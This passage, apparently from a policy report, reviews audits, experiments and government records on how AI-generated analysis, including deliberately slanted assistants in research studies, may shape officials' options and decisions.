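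Every model had a default stance on at least 70% of the 212 issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180, and on 111 of those it was clearly for or against. The defaults were very similar across models from four developers. On the 20 issues where the researchers compared the models with American voters, all eight models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Some agreement is welcome, since the issues include domestic violence and fascism, but people legitimately disagree on most of them.

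Ge and colleagues also found that models make similar choices. Among the leading models, the correlation between the choices of any two reasoning models was above 0.8, and the same was true of any two conversational models. The correlation between a reasoning model and a conversational model was usually 0.6 or less.

The leading reasoning models agreed with each other largely because they had found the same answer. Their choices were very close to those of an ideal player who always takes the higher average payoff. The conversational models agreed with each other just as closely, but their choices had a correlation below 0.5 with the ideal player's. Their agreement is more worrying because they must have made many of the same mistakes.

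Neither study measured whether models leave out the same options. Researchers could check this by counting the human claims that all five models missed in the public DOCKET outputs. Based on each model's average miss rate, all five would miss about 12% of the claims if their omissions were independent, and about 60% if they overlapped as much as possible. Some overlap is inevitable because some claims are too unusual for any model to predict, but a figure near 60% would mean asking a second or third model adds almost nothing.

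### Choosing a baseline

All these findings depend on what the researchers compared the models with. In a study of Norway's 2025 election campaign, Stefan Geiß compared chatbot answers with search results and news coverage. For ordinary questions, the chatbots emphasised much the same issues and candidates as the news media. The main difference was that the chatbots gave the major parties roughly equal attention, while the news media concentrated on the largest.

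The newspapers were skewed and the chatbots were not if parties deserve equal attention, but if attention should be proportional to votes, it was probably the chatbots that were skewed, towards small parties. The data can't show which standard is right. The same choice arises when a model summarises a consultation in which 90% of people want one thing. The chatbots' answers also changed when users mentioned their job or ideology, so there was no single chatbot answer to compare with the news.

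The public record that DOCKET uses is itself skewed. Of the comments the researchers could analyse, about 164,000 came from industry and about 5,500 from labour unions. A model that imitated this record perfectly would reproduce that imbalance and miss any option that no organised group had proposed.

AI companies don't agree on the right standard either. Metaxa and Engler note that Anthropic says it aims for even-handedness, while OpenAI stresses objectivity. They argue that trade-offs between neutrality and accuracy have no objective solution. A model that gave equal space to both sides of a settled factual question would be even-handed, but it would mislead readers.

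Tests that compare an adviser's answers to different wordings of a question need no outside standard, but for the same reason they can't detect something the adviser always omits. An adviser who left buses off a list of options under every wording would pass. To detect that omission, an auditor needs a separate list that includes buses, and someone has to decide what else belongs on it.

The baseline can also go out of date, because companies sometimes change their models without announcing it. Metaxa and Engler ask models the same questions every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused questions about abortion more often, then returned to its normal rate a week later. The researchers don't claim to know why. An auditor who tested the model in only one week could have missed the change or mistaken it for the model's usual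 behavior.

To measure steering, it is most useful to compare the AI system's analysis with the one an official would have received without it. None of these audits compares a model's briefing with one a civil servant wrote from the same material. A department could do this by having a civil servant and a model list options separately. Suppose the civil servant lists six options and the model eight, with four in common. Of the ten distinct options, the civil servant missed four and the model missed two.

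The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many options both missed. The model found four of the civil servant's six options, or two-thirds. If the model's eight options are also two-thirds of all the workable ones, there are 12 in total, and two are on neither list. This assumes that the model and the civil servant miss options independently. A model that learned from documents civil servants wrote may well miss the same options they do, in which case more than two are missing from both lists.

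## Experiments on people who read or write with AI analysis

Researchers can audit a model's output to count what it leaves out, but to learn whether the omissions change anyone's decisions, they have to give people the output and measure what those people think or choose afterwards. In several of the main experiments, researchers slanted the model on purpose, which makes an effect easier to detect but makes the results harder to apply to models that nobody has slanted.

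### Writing with a slanted assistant

In an early demonstration, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the model argue to about half of these people that social media is good for society, and to the others that it is bad.

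People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good for society. Their own opinions also moved, but less. In a survey after the task, 45% of them said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. The assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the other direction.

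Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any text from the assistant, and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. The assistant most affected people who finished quickly, but it also shifted the writing of those who took four to six minutes. The slant appeared from the first sentence and stayed about the same, which is evidence against the model's arguments having gradually persuaded people. Only 30% of participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant disagreed with them, and only 10% noticed when it agreed.

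The effect on what people wrote was about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice the effect on what they said they believed. A minister who reads a memo written this way may therefore get a more slanted account than its author would give in person. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how a writer's use of AI changes how readers see the writer and their opinions.

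Jakesch and colleagues call the effect "latent persuasion" and note that a model may be opinionated "by accident". They slanted their own model deliberately, but one hidden instruction was not enough to maintain the slant. The model started to agree with participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second instruction just before each participant's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant gets no such reminder, so it may well go along with writers who have firm views and mainly influence those who don't.

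### Whether warnings help

The same Cornell University laboratory then ran two more experiments, led by the doctoral candidate Sterling Williams-Ceci, with over 2,500 participants in total. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a 1-to-5 scale, than people who did not. The shift also occurred among participants who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading them seems to be enough. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

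The researchers also warned some participants beforehand that the AI would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 study and the later ones, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". A chatbot-style disclaimer that the model can make mistakes did not remove the effect either.

These warnings, as reported, were general. An official can correct for a bias, as in the flood-defence example, only if he knows its size and direction, and he learns neither from hearing that an AI is biased. A warning such as "this model rarely suggests dropping a proposed rule" would give officials something to check, but the reports on these experiments do not describe testing one that specific.

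Naaman says he now turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Officials could likewise list the options they can think of before reading a model's list. This would at least leave a record of their initial ideas, but it is Naaman's personal habit, and his team has not shown that it works.

### Dividing a city's budget

Neither of those studies asked anyone to make a decision, but in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), participants played a mayor allocating a city budget. The researchers recruited 299 Americans online, 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans. Each participant divided the remaining budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They then showed their plan to a chatbot, discussed it in at least three messages, and submitted a final version.

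The chatbot was GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model. The researchers used hidden instructions to create liberal, conservative and neutral versions, then randomly assigned each participant to one without mentioning that a model might be biased. The largest changes were among people who talked to a model with political views opposed to their own.

| Average change in share of the budget (percentage points) | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
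|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In both columns, about 8.4% of the budget moved between the two categories that liberals tend to favour and the two that conservatives tend to favour, after a conversation that averaged about five messages. On a $100 million budget, that would be $8.4 million.

The table compares each person's final plan with their first one, but people might have revised their plans after talking to any chatbot, so comparing the slanted models with the neutral one is a fairer test. Of the 16 such comparisons, one for each combination of party, slant and budget category, 12 were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence that the slant mattered is good overall but weaker for some categories. For example, the Republicans' cut to veterans' services was no larger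 than chance could explain.

Fisher and colleagues say in their discussion that people moved even further when the model shared their politics. This is hard to reconcile with their results, in which participants from both parties changed their budgets most after talking to the opposing model. They probably did so because people who already agree with a model have less left to change.

Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in each conversation, such as appeals to values or authority, and found no significant difference among the conservative, liberal and neutral models. But the framing differed. The conservative model's responses focused more on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal model's on a more equitable society. A mayor who checked each statement for errors might find none and still receive quite different advice depending on the model.

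The task probably made people easier to influence than a real mayor would be. The city was imaginary, so they had no voters to answer to and no local knowledge to check the model's suggestions against. They also had no other adviser, so it was reasonable that 48% asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget.

### Recognising bias and knowing about AI

About 54% of the people who used a slanted model realised that it was biased, but they moved about as far as those who did not. This fits the Cornell result on warnings, but it's weaker evidence because the researchers didn't choose at random who would notice. More obvious bias may also have been more influential. Fisher and colleagues also caution that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference.

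They are more hopeful about knowledge of AI, and suggest that education may be a more robust solution than changing the models alone. The evidence for this is weak. Participants rated their own knowledge, and the researchers checked, separately for each party, whether it made a difference to two opinion questions and four budget categories. Of those 12 checks, one gave a clear result and two gave marginal ones, which could be chance. Even if the pattern is real, people who say they know a lot about AI probably differ from others in ways that a training course would not change. An experiment that gave the course to a random half of the participants could settle this.

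### Slant that nobody planted

Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong slant because they wanted to know whether someone could use a model to shift opinions. Planting a slant is a sensible way to test that. The results are relevant to cases where a company or government might slant a model deliberately, but they are weaker evidence about models like those in the audits, whose skew nobody seems to have chosen.

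In the experiment on social media, 86% of the full sentences that the assistant suggested took the intended side, 8% were balanced, and at most 6% took the other side. That imbalance of about 80 points raised the share of people who approved of social media by 10 points. If the effect shrinks in proportion, a model whose suggestions split 60% to 40% would raise the share by about 2.5 points. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the effect is proportional. A study would need about 6,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change that small, which helps explain why researchers plant stronger slants.

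Ordinary models are not always so evenly divided. Those that Röttger and colleagues tested took one side by default on many political issues, and on some issues this slant might be close to a planted one. A small effect could also add up if thousands of officials used the same model for years, because the model would push them all the same way.

Fisher's team found a possible case of influence they had not deliberately built into the model in another part of their study. Participants gave their opinions on two little-known topics before and after a conversation with the chatbot. One was a topic that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900. On topics of this kind, even the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, so far that the liberal model had no further effect.

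This could reflect bias in a model that nobody had told to take sides. But about 81% of participants began by asking what the topic was, and learning what a wildlife law does might lead many people to support it, whoever explains it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed another group that read about the law in an encyclopedia or another source both parties trusted.

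### Summaries that change a choice

Summaries offer a better test of skew that researchers did not plant, because each summary can be compared with its original. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise product reviews and news interviews, then had another model label each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in about 26% of cases. About 10% of summaries gave noticeably more weight to the beginning of the text than to the middle.

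The team then tested whether such changes affect choices. In the experiment, described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The gap is 32 percentage points, so readers of summaries were about 62% more likely to say they would buy, not 32% as the university and the researchers both report.

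Nobody had told the models to make the products sound better, so the result is evidence that unintended changes can affect what people choose. But the researchers picked examples in which the summary had drastically changed the tone, for instance from negative to positive. Such cases are rare. In an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, between 1.4% and 2.2% of review summaries turned a negative review into a positive one, depending on the model. If each of those raised the chance of a purchase by 32 percentage points, the average effect across all summaries would be 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

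Other changes went in the opposite direction. About 8% of GPT-3.5's summaries were more positive than the review, and about 8% were more negative. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini made reviews sound worse more than twice as often as it made them sound better. GPT-3.5's errors showed no overall skew, so their effects may largely cancel out across many decisions. But one bad summary can still mislead an official who relies on it for a single decision.

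The measure also counts some changes that may be improvements. In one example, a customer praises a tablet at length, then complains about the storage and battery and decides to return it. The labelling model rated the review neutral and the summary negative. A shopper who learned mainly that the customer was returning the tablet would not be badly misled. Summaries of policy consultation responses raise the same difficulty, because giving every sentence equal weight can hide what the respondent most wants.

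Asking a model to be fair did not help much. When the researchers told one of Meta's Llama models to be an unbiased summariser and not to leave out any part of a review, the share of summaries that changed the tone went from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the share that favoured the beginning of the review rose from 7% to 23%. None of the 18 remedies they tried worked for every model and every problem. Most of the models were small, and all were well behind the best available in 2026, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

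### Policymakers as readers

Shoppers and online volunteers may react differently from people who read policy analysis at work. In *Man vs. Machine*, Keenan, Koo and colleagues (2024) recruited 366 people in eleven countries in Africa and Asia, mainly through the mailing lists of a food policy institute. About 35% said they had high or very high influence on policy, and many of the others were researchers. Each read a blog post about a study on food or farming. A person had written some of the posts, and ChatGPT had written the others from the same studies. The experimenters also told each reader, at random, either that a team of researchers had written the post or that the team had used AI to generate it, regardless of which was true.

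| Share rating the post high or very high in quality | Told that researchers wrote it | Told that researchers used AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 70% | 60% |
| ChatGPT wrote it | 54% | 65% |

These percentages are derived from the study's statistical estimates. Readers thought less of ChatGPT's posts when they believed that researchers had written them, but this penalty mostly disappeared when a notice told them about the AI. Keenan and colleagues conclude that disclosure solves the problem. But the notice also said that the researchers had reviewed and edited the post and took full responsibility for it, so readers may have been responding to that assurance.

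ChatGPT's posts also scored lower for representing a range of views. This hints that the posts left some views out, though readers could not know which ones were missing unless they knew the subject.

Neither the true author nor the stated one made a detectable difference to whether readers intended to share the post, look up the research or use it in decisions. Keenan and colleagues infer that researchers can use AI without reducing engagement, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a drop of about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Readers' intentions also don't show which policy they favoured afterwards. The study's registration, *Evaluating the efficacy and role of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policy making* (Breisinger et al., 2023), lists perceived quality and intended engagement as the planned measures, so the study was not designed to test steering.

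*Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (Bazzoli et al., 2025) describes the registered design of an experiment in Italy that tested what kind of analysis policymakers would choose to commission. In that design, participants imagined that they had three months to prepare a policy proposal and needed a review of the scientific evidence. They made eight choices between pairs of reviews that differed in price, delivery time and author. Experts might take two months and charge €4,000, while an AI model might take a day and cost €250. In a third kind of review, experts checked an AI model's work.

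The results have appeared in summary. Burlacu reports in *GenAI* that the 813 participating policymakers strongly disliked reviews produced by AI alone, even when these were cheaper and faster. At the same price and speed, they preferred AI reviews checked by experts to reviews written by experts. They accepted AI more readily when they learned that the model had been validated by comparing its output with that of human experts.

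These are preferences about hypothetical purchases, so they do not show whether an AI review would change a policy. They suggest that policymakers may often receive AI analysis that an expert has approved. How much protection that approval gives depends on what the expert does. Alessa and colleagues cite research by Alexander Choi and co-authors, which found that experts who used language models accepted the models' suggestions with little revision. Even an expert who corrects every error in a draft can miss an option that the draft leaves out. Validating a model against experts has the same weakness, because the comparison will not reveal an option that both leave out.

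### A trial with working officials

*Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva et al., 2026) describes a planned trial in Sri Lanka that will follow about 60 officials who draft or review policy documents in their actual jobs. About 30, chosen at random, will get an AI system that searches and summarises policy evidence, and the trial will compare them with the rest, who will not get it. The trial is registered to run from September 2026 to September 2027, so there are no final results yet.

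Nobody has slanted this system on purpose, so the trial is more relevant to unintended steering than the experiments with planted slants. The system's library could still skew its answers. It holds Sri Lankan government documents and evaluations from international organisations such as USAID, the American aid agency. An official who asks what has worked elsewhere will mostly get information about programmes that these organisations chose to evaluate. A policy that none of them tried may not appear, even if the system reports the library's contents faithfully.

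The trial is too small to detect most of the effects that other experiments have found. The researchers calculate that it can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.73 standard deviations, over three times the shift in opinion that the slanted writing assistant produced. Detecting that shift would take more than 300 officials in each group. The trial's main outcomes also come from a questionnaire about officials' attitudes to evidence and AI and how they use evidence.

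The secondary outcome may be more useful. The researchers will collect policy documents and code how the documents use research. They could also list the options that each document considers. If officials with the system consistently discussed different options from colleagues without it, that would be evidence of steering in real policy work, and the researchers would not have to ask officials whether the system had influenced them.

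## Records of AI use inside governments

The planned Sri Lankan trial should show how some officials use an AI system in their own jobs. Elsewhere, evidence of how governments use AI comes mostly from announcements, transparency registers and freedom of information requests. Much of it concerns chatbots that help citizens find a service, and these chatbots have little to do with the options ministers see. To look for steering, we need evidence from the earlier stage when officials define the problem and list possible responses.

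Some governments openly use AI at that stage. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* reports that British officials increasingly use language models to synthesise evidence and suggest a policy to achieve a goal. Singapore's officials have Pair Chat, which helps with research and generating ideas, and Ideathon, a brainstorming tool that lets them set how creative its answers are.

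At a civil service festival in 2024, British developers demonstrated an assistant called Redbox. It analysed a document about problems with the electricity grid and summarised ideas for improvement from a report by Ofgem, the energy regulator. An official who used it this way would get Ofgem's options, and even a perfect summary would omit anything the report had missed.

### Redbox and what replaced it

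In April 2025 DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, published an official record of Redbox, a tool that let civil servants use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on sensitive documents. About 2,000 people in DSIT, the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office were using it to summarise papers, group ideas by theme and turn rough notes into sentences. AlgorithmWatch reports that by that summer Redbox had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week, or about five messages per user each week. Those users were a little over 1% of the civil service, which had about 520,000 staff according to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026). Redbox may matter more than that share suggests, because it was used in the prime minister's office.

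In the record, DSIT says that Redbox was not integrated into any decision-making process, because users chose what to ask and what to do with the answers. DSIT also credits Redbox with "aiding in decision-making and policy development" by finding relevant information. Both claims can be true if users kept the authority to decide while Redbox affected what they knew when deciding.

DSIT listed as a risk that some users chatted with Redbox without giving it any documents. Redbox didn't search the internet, so its answers then depended on the question and the model's training, and the official had no source to check them against. Users could rate each answer's helpfulness from one to five stars. These ratings might reveal a bad summary, but they wouldn't reveal a missing option that the official didn't know about.

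Researchers probably can't go back and count the omissions. Redbox stored what users entered for 30 days, and not even administrators could read it. This protected sensitive papers, but it means most of the evidence is presumably gone unless officials saved their own copies.

The government was winding Redbox down by October 2025, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. The Cabinet Office turned to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 civil servants. The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version, renamed DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the department replaced a blank chat box with tools for particular jobs.

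One of those tools checks submissions, the papers in which officials advise ministers. A policy adviser said it "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases" and called it "an independent pair of eyes". A checker like this could strengthen the case for the recommended option without identifying options that the paper leaves out. If another model drafted the paper, the checker may also be less independent than it looks, since models from different companies tend to take similar positions. The department is also developing a negotiation planner that uses trade precedents. A planner that relied only on what governments have agreed before would be a poor source of new ideas.

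### Ministers' own chatbots

After a freedom of information request by *New Scientist*, the British government released seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. He asked, for instance, which podcasts to appear on and what "digital inclusion" means. The question that came closest to defining a policy problem was why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The wording implies that adoption is too slow, and each cause a chatbot might list suggests a remedy, such as training if firms lack skills or a subsidy if costs are high. If many firms have no good use for AI yet, the government may not need to do anything. The prompts don't show whether Kyle acted on any answer, and the government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious".

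Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described much heavier use to the newspaper *Die Zeit*. He said he often spends one or two hours a day structuring his thoughts with AI chatbots, particularly Anthropic's Claude. He gives the chatbot his rough ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the result, and then repeats the process, usually for four or five rounds. If he asks for new ideas in every round, he gets between 8 and 15 suggestions per session.

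When AlgorithmWatch requested Wildberger's official prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister. That reply and his statement that he thinks aloud to a chatbot could both be literally true if the ministry doesn't count thinking aloud as official use. But a minister's thoughts about digital policy affect what his ministry does, whichever account he uses, and thinking aloud is the kind of use most likely to influence which problems he takes up. Wildberger does start with his own ideas, which may give him some protection from that influence, but nobody can compare those ideas with the ones he kept without seeing the prompts.

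The German research ministry gave a similar answer about its own minister. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said he tried AI on a pension bill and found it astonishing, "even down to specific wording", but he did not name the tool. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish departments have denied using AI to answer questions from members of parliament or the media. Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools for other work. The German case is a reason to check exactly which uses such a denial covers.

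### Sorting what the public sends in

AI can also affect the agenda when it sorts responses to a public consultation. The UK government has a tool for this called Consult, which it says summarises and groups responses a thousand times faster than human analysts. The Scottish government used it for a consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, and British ministers hope it will save up to £20 million in staff costs, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*. Officials who read only the groups will see the problem in the tool's categories, and the figures for speed and savings don't show what happens to responses that fit none of those categories.

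An AI program also helped analyse submissions to the UK's Strategic Defence Review. According to Army Technology, more than 1,700 people and organisations sent in over 8,000 answers. At five minutes each, one person would need about 17 working weeks to read them all, so the reviewers would probably have relied on someone's summary even without AI. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, said that the three reviewers alone made the drafting decisions, but that doesn't show which submissions reached them or in what form.

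According to Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed*, the UK government refused to name the AI program used in the review, arguing that disclosure would probably harm strategy development and military capability. Researchers can't repeat an analysis when they don't know which program produced it, whereas they could rerun an old acid rain model with an option its builders had left out.

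American agencies sometimes receive far more comments than this. DOCKET, a study conducted outside the agencies, tested models on American rules, so its results show what an agency could miss if it relied on those models, but not how agencies use AI.

### Who worded a document and who had the idea

In April 2026, Pollard told Parliament that defence officials may use approved AI tools to help draft policy and legislation, but remain responsible for finalising and approving the results (Pollard 2026, *Ministry of Defence*). That November, Thomas reported that the ministry does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces (Thomas 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*).

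A few weeks later the *Telegraph* tried to measure AI use by checking 260 policy documents that British departments had released over four months. According to a Russian news summary, Infox.ru's *Telegraph* (2026), the newspaper found that 7% of them, or about 18, were written by AI or with its help. It put the AI share of the text at 85% in one Ministry of Defence document and above 70% in some documents from the foreign and environment departments. The defence ministry has no central record of its AI use, so it would have trouble confirming or refuting the 85% figure.

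The *Telegraph* used a detector from the company Pangram. The detector splits a document into segments and looks for patterns typical of AI writing. A score of 30% on a ten-page paper means about three pages show those patterns. Pangram puts the detector's false-alarm rate at about 1 in 10,000. If that rate held here, false alarms could not explain 18 documents out of 260. But Pangram advises against using the detector on short bullet lists and template-based writing, both common in government papers.

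A more basic problem is that a detector tests whether AI worded a passage, which may differ from whether AI supplied the idea. Suppose one official asks a chatbot how to relieve traffic, takes options from its answer and writes the paper in her own words. The detector would probably find nothing. Now suppose a colleague thinks of the options himself and has a chatbot turn his rough notes into paragraphs. The detector might flag nearly the whole paper, even though the chatbot influenced the options much more in the first case. The 7% figure is therefore useful evidence about drafting, but it could be far too high or far too low as a measure of how much AI steers policy.

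Surveys suggest that AI use is more common than that figure might imply. In the autumn 2025 Civil Service People Survey, a quarter of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week (Dunton 2026, *People Survey 2025*). But the question was about time saved, so the answers don't distinguish someone who used AI to write up meetings from someone who used it to draft options for a minister. Bowie (2026), in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, found that civil servants used AI unevenly, for some things and in some places.

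An earlier government trial gave Copilot to over 20,000 civil servants for three months. Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* mentions policy officials who used it to cut through jargon and streamline consultations. Microsoft sells Copilot, and the headline figure again measures time saved. A survey could ask officials directly whether a chatbot had suggested an option that went to a minister, but they could report only the suggestions they remembered, not what the chatbot had omitted.

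### The tariff formula

The best-known claim that a chatbot set policy concerns the tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025. They included high rates on some very poor countries that buy little from the United States. Observers worked out that the administration had divided the American trade deficit in goods with each country by imports from that country and halved the result, with a minimum tariff of 10%. If Americans bought $100 million of goods from a country and sold it $40 million, the deficit would be $60 million. Dividing that by the $100 million of imports gives 60%, and halving it gives a 30% tariff.

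The Office of the US Trade Representative published a version of the formula with two extra terms for how prices and imports respond to tariffs. It set one at 4 and the other at 0.25, so they multiplied to 1 and did not change the result. In its explanation, the office described the rate before halving as the tariff needed to balance trade with each country, and did not mention a chatbot.

AlgorithmWatch reports that several chatbots, when asked how to "solve" trade deficits, gave the same basic formula, along with warnings that it was extremely simplistic and risky. This shows that a chatbot could have supplied the formula but not that one did, and AlgorithmWatch calls the link "unprovable". Observers had worked out the formula before they compared it with the chatbots' answers, and someone who knows an answer can easily word a question that leads to it. An official could also have devised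 the formula without help, since it is mostly one trade figure divided by another. The officials and the chatbots may also have drawn on the same earlier writing.

The administration's silence about chatbots is only weak evidence against the claim, because officials might not volunteer that they had used one. Dated prompts or early drafts could settle it. Even if these showed that an official had asked a chatbot, Trump's long-standing complaints about trade deficits would better explain the policy's goal. The chatbot would have influenced how much each country paid, which is a large effect. But the officials would also have ignored its warnings, so they would have been picking from its advice more than following it.

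### What official guidance asks for

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires British departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about particular people or groups. Tools that summarise consultation responses are included, but analytical models that support broad policy-making are usually exempt, as is ad hoc use of Copilot to summarise meetings. The current guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, keeps the same basic scope. A department would have to publish a record of a system that scores benefit claims, but probably not of an official's chatbot conversation about which benefits to reform.

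The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes a March 2026 government evaluation of how well these records increase public understanding and trust. That is a separate question from whether keeping a record changes the advice that ministers receive.

In the same month, a member of the House of Lords asked what guidance civil servants had on using AI to draft policy advice. The minister pointed to cross-government guidance, training and an online AI Knowledge Hub (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The UK's AI Playbook tells officials to review and validate what AI produces. AlgorithmWatch objects that this assumes the reviewer can tell what the AI contributed. Such a review, like an expert's approval of a draft, also does little about options the draft leaves out.

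Trying several prompts is a better remedy for omissions. The Bennett School of Public Policy's guide for civil servants (2025) and Germany's federal guidelines both recommend it. The DOCKET tests provide some evidence for it, since asking a model for several points of view broadened its list, though it also made the list much longer. Merely rewording the same question would probably help less. Some guidance also encourages officials to tell the model which minister a paper is for. That may improve the style, but AlgorithmWatch's tests suggest that it can also change the model's account of what the evidence supports.

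Officials also choose how a model processes their documents. They can paste one paper into a chat window, run a whole archive through a commercial model, or have a statistical model map the archive by topic. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Leam (2026) reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tried four such approaches on 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing between them. Officials have to weigh speed, cost, depth and oversight, and their choice affects what evidence the government sees. A useful record would therefore include the method as well as the prompt.

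Advice to combine human judgement with AI rests partly on evidence from tasks quite unlike policy work. At a European Union webinar in June 2026, Julien Gossé of the European Commission cited a study of bird identification in which people were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%, according to Knowledge4Policy's *GenAI in evidence-informed policymaking* (2026). The result is encouraging, but researchers can check a bird's identification against its correct name, whereas they have no correct answer against which to check a list of policy options.

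Outside reviewers use AI too. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews the evidence for new British regulations, has found AI very useful for searching and summarising documents. It is still asking whether AI can improve the quality of scrutiny. If a department drafts its case with one model and the committee summarises it with a similar one, both could miss the same problem.

Switzerland's centre for AI in government says officials must be able to justify any decision based on generative AI output. This requires more than checking for errors, but a transport minister could still justify choosing a bypass over a tunnel without explaining why nobody considered buses. AlgorithmWatch wants officials to show how they challenged or accepted the AI's choices. It also wants organisations to compare use across staff, because reviewing one official's use cannot reveal that a chatbot has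 given many officials the same skewed answer. It asks whether documentation would change anyone's behaviour or just create paperwork.

All these safeguards depend on officials who know a subject well enough to notice what is missing. The Institute for Government points out that junior officials have traditionally built this knowledge by gathering evidence and turning it into proposals, work that AI now does quickly. It suggests reserving some of these tasks for junior officials, even if that is less efficient, while departments try other ways of training people, such as having future policy officials work in frontline services first.

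## The argument from human experts to AI systems without goals

Officials who know a subject well can notice what an analysis leaves out, but they most need analysis on subjects they don't know well. An argument that AI systems could steer policy without any goal of gaining power starts from this point. It has five steps:

1. Officials who face problems they only partly understand rely on someone else's analysis.
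2. Any analysis short enough to use leaves out some options and describes the rest in one way rather than another.
3. When many officials use the same AI system, or systems that resemble each other, these omissions and descriptions lean in a consistent direction.
4. Some officials therefore decide differently than they would have with a fuller list or another description.
5. Nothing in this sequence requires the system to seek power, so AI analysis can steer policy without seeking it.

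Officials clearly rely on analysis, and Haas attributes this partly to the growth of government. Around 1950 there were 70 independent countries with about 12 ministries each. By 1975 there were 140 with nearly 18 each, and their work had become more technical. Advisers must also choose which options to present. A department with ten possible measures for a congested road could combine them in 1,024 ways, too many for a minister to read about.

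Audits give some support to the claim that models lean consistently, but only for certain models and kinds of question. One finding, for example, is that GPT-5-mini rarely opposed a proposed rule outright. The link between the analysis and the decision is the weakest step. Slanted chatbots changed how people divided an imaginary city budget, but nobody has yet shown that an ordinary model's omissions change what real officials decide. If the other steps hold, the conclusion follows, because the engineer who filled in a template also steered the minister without wanting anything.

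The argument shows that such steering is possible, but not how much to expect. If an omission changed 2% of decisions, a minister who makes 50 decisions would probably never notice. A government that makes 10,000 would make 200 of them differently, all away from the same option.

### Haas's four features

Haas defined an epistemic community by its values, causal beliefs, standards of validity and common policy enterprise. AI systems match some of these features much better than others.

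Haas expects experts' shared values to outweigh the pressure to give advice that suits senior policymakers or the experts' own careers. AI models have default leanings on many political issues, but a model's position changes as soon as a user tells it to write as a union or a company. Its leanings can affect officials who give no such instruction, but they don't lead the model to resist when an official tells it which side to argue.

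Causal beliefs are the closest match. Models learn from much of the same text and tend to give similar accounts of what causes what. But a Keynesian economist is committed to one theory of slumps, while a model can explain that theory and its rivals to anyone who asks. An official who doesn't know the rivals exist won't ask about them, and will get the model's default account.

Members of an epistemic community set their own standards of evidence and argue about them. An AI model's developers and the people who rate its answers during training set its standards, and they may know nothing about transport or fisheries. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that AI systems lack the signs that help people spot an unreliable expert, such as hesitation, self-doubt and reasoning that others can follow. This is less true of models that set out their reasoning, but an official still can't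 tell from it what the model never considered.

AI systems have no common policy enterprise. Scientists spent decades pressing the whaling commission for lower catches. A chatbot may answer a question about whales and then one about school meals, but it does nothing to advance either cause between questions. The companies that build chatbots aim to improve and sell them, which gives them little reason to favour one fisheries policy over another, although they do have a stake in how governments regulate AI.

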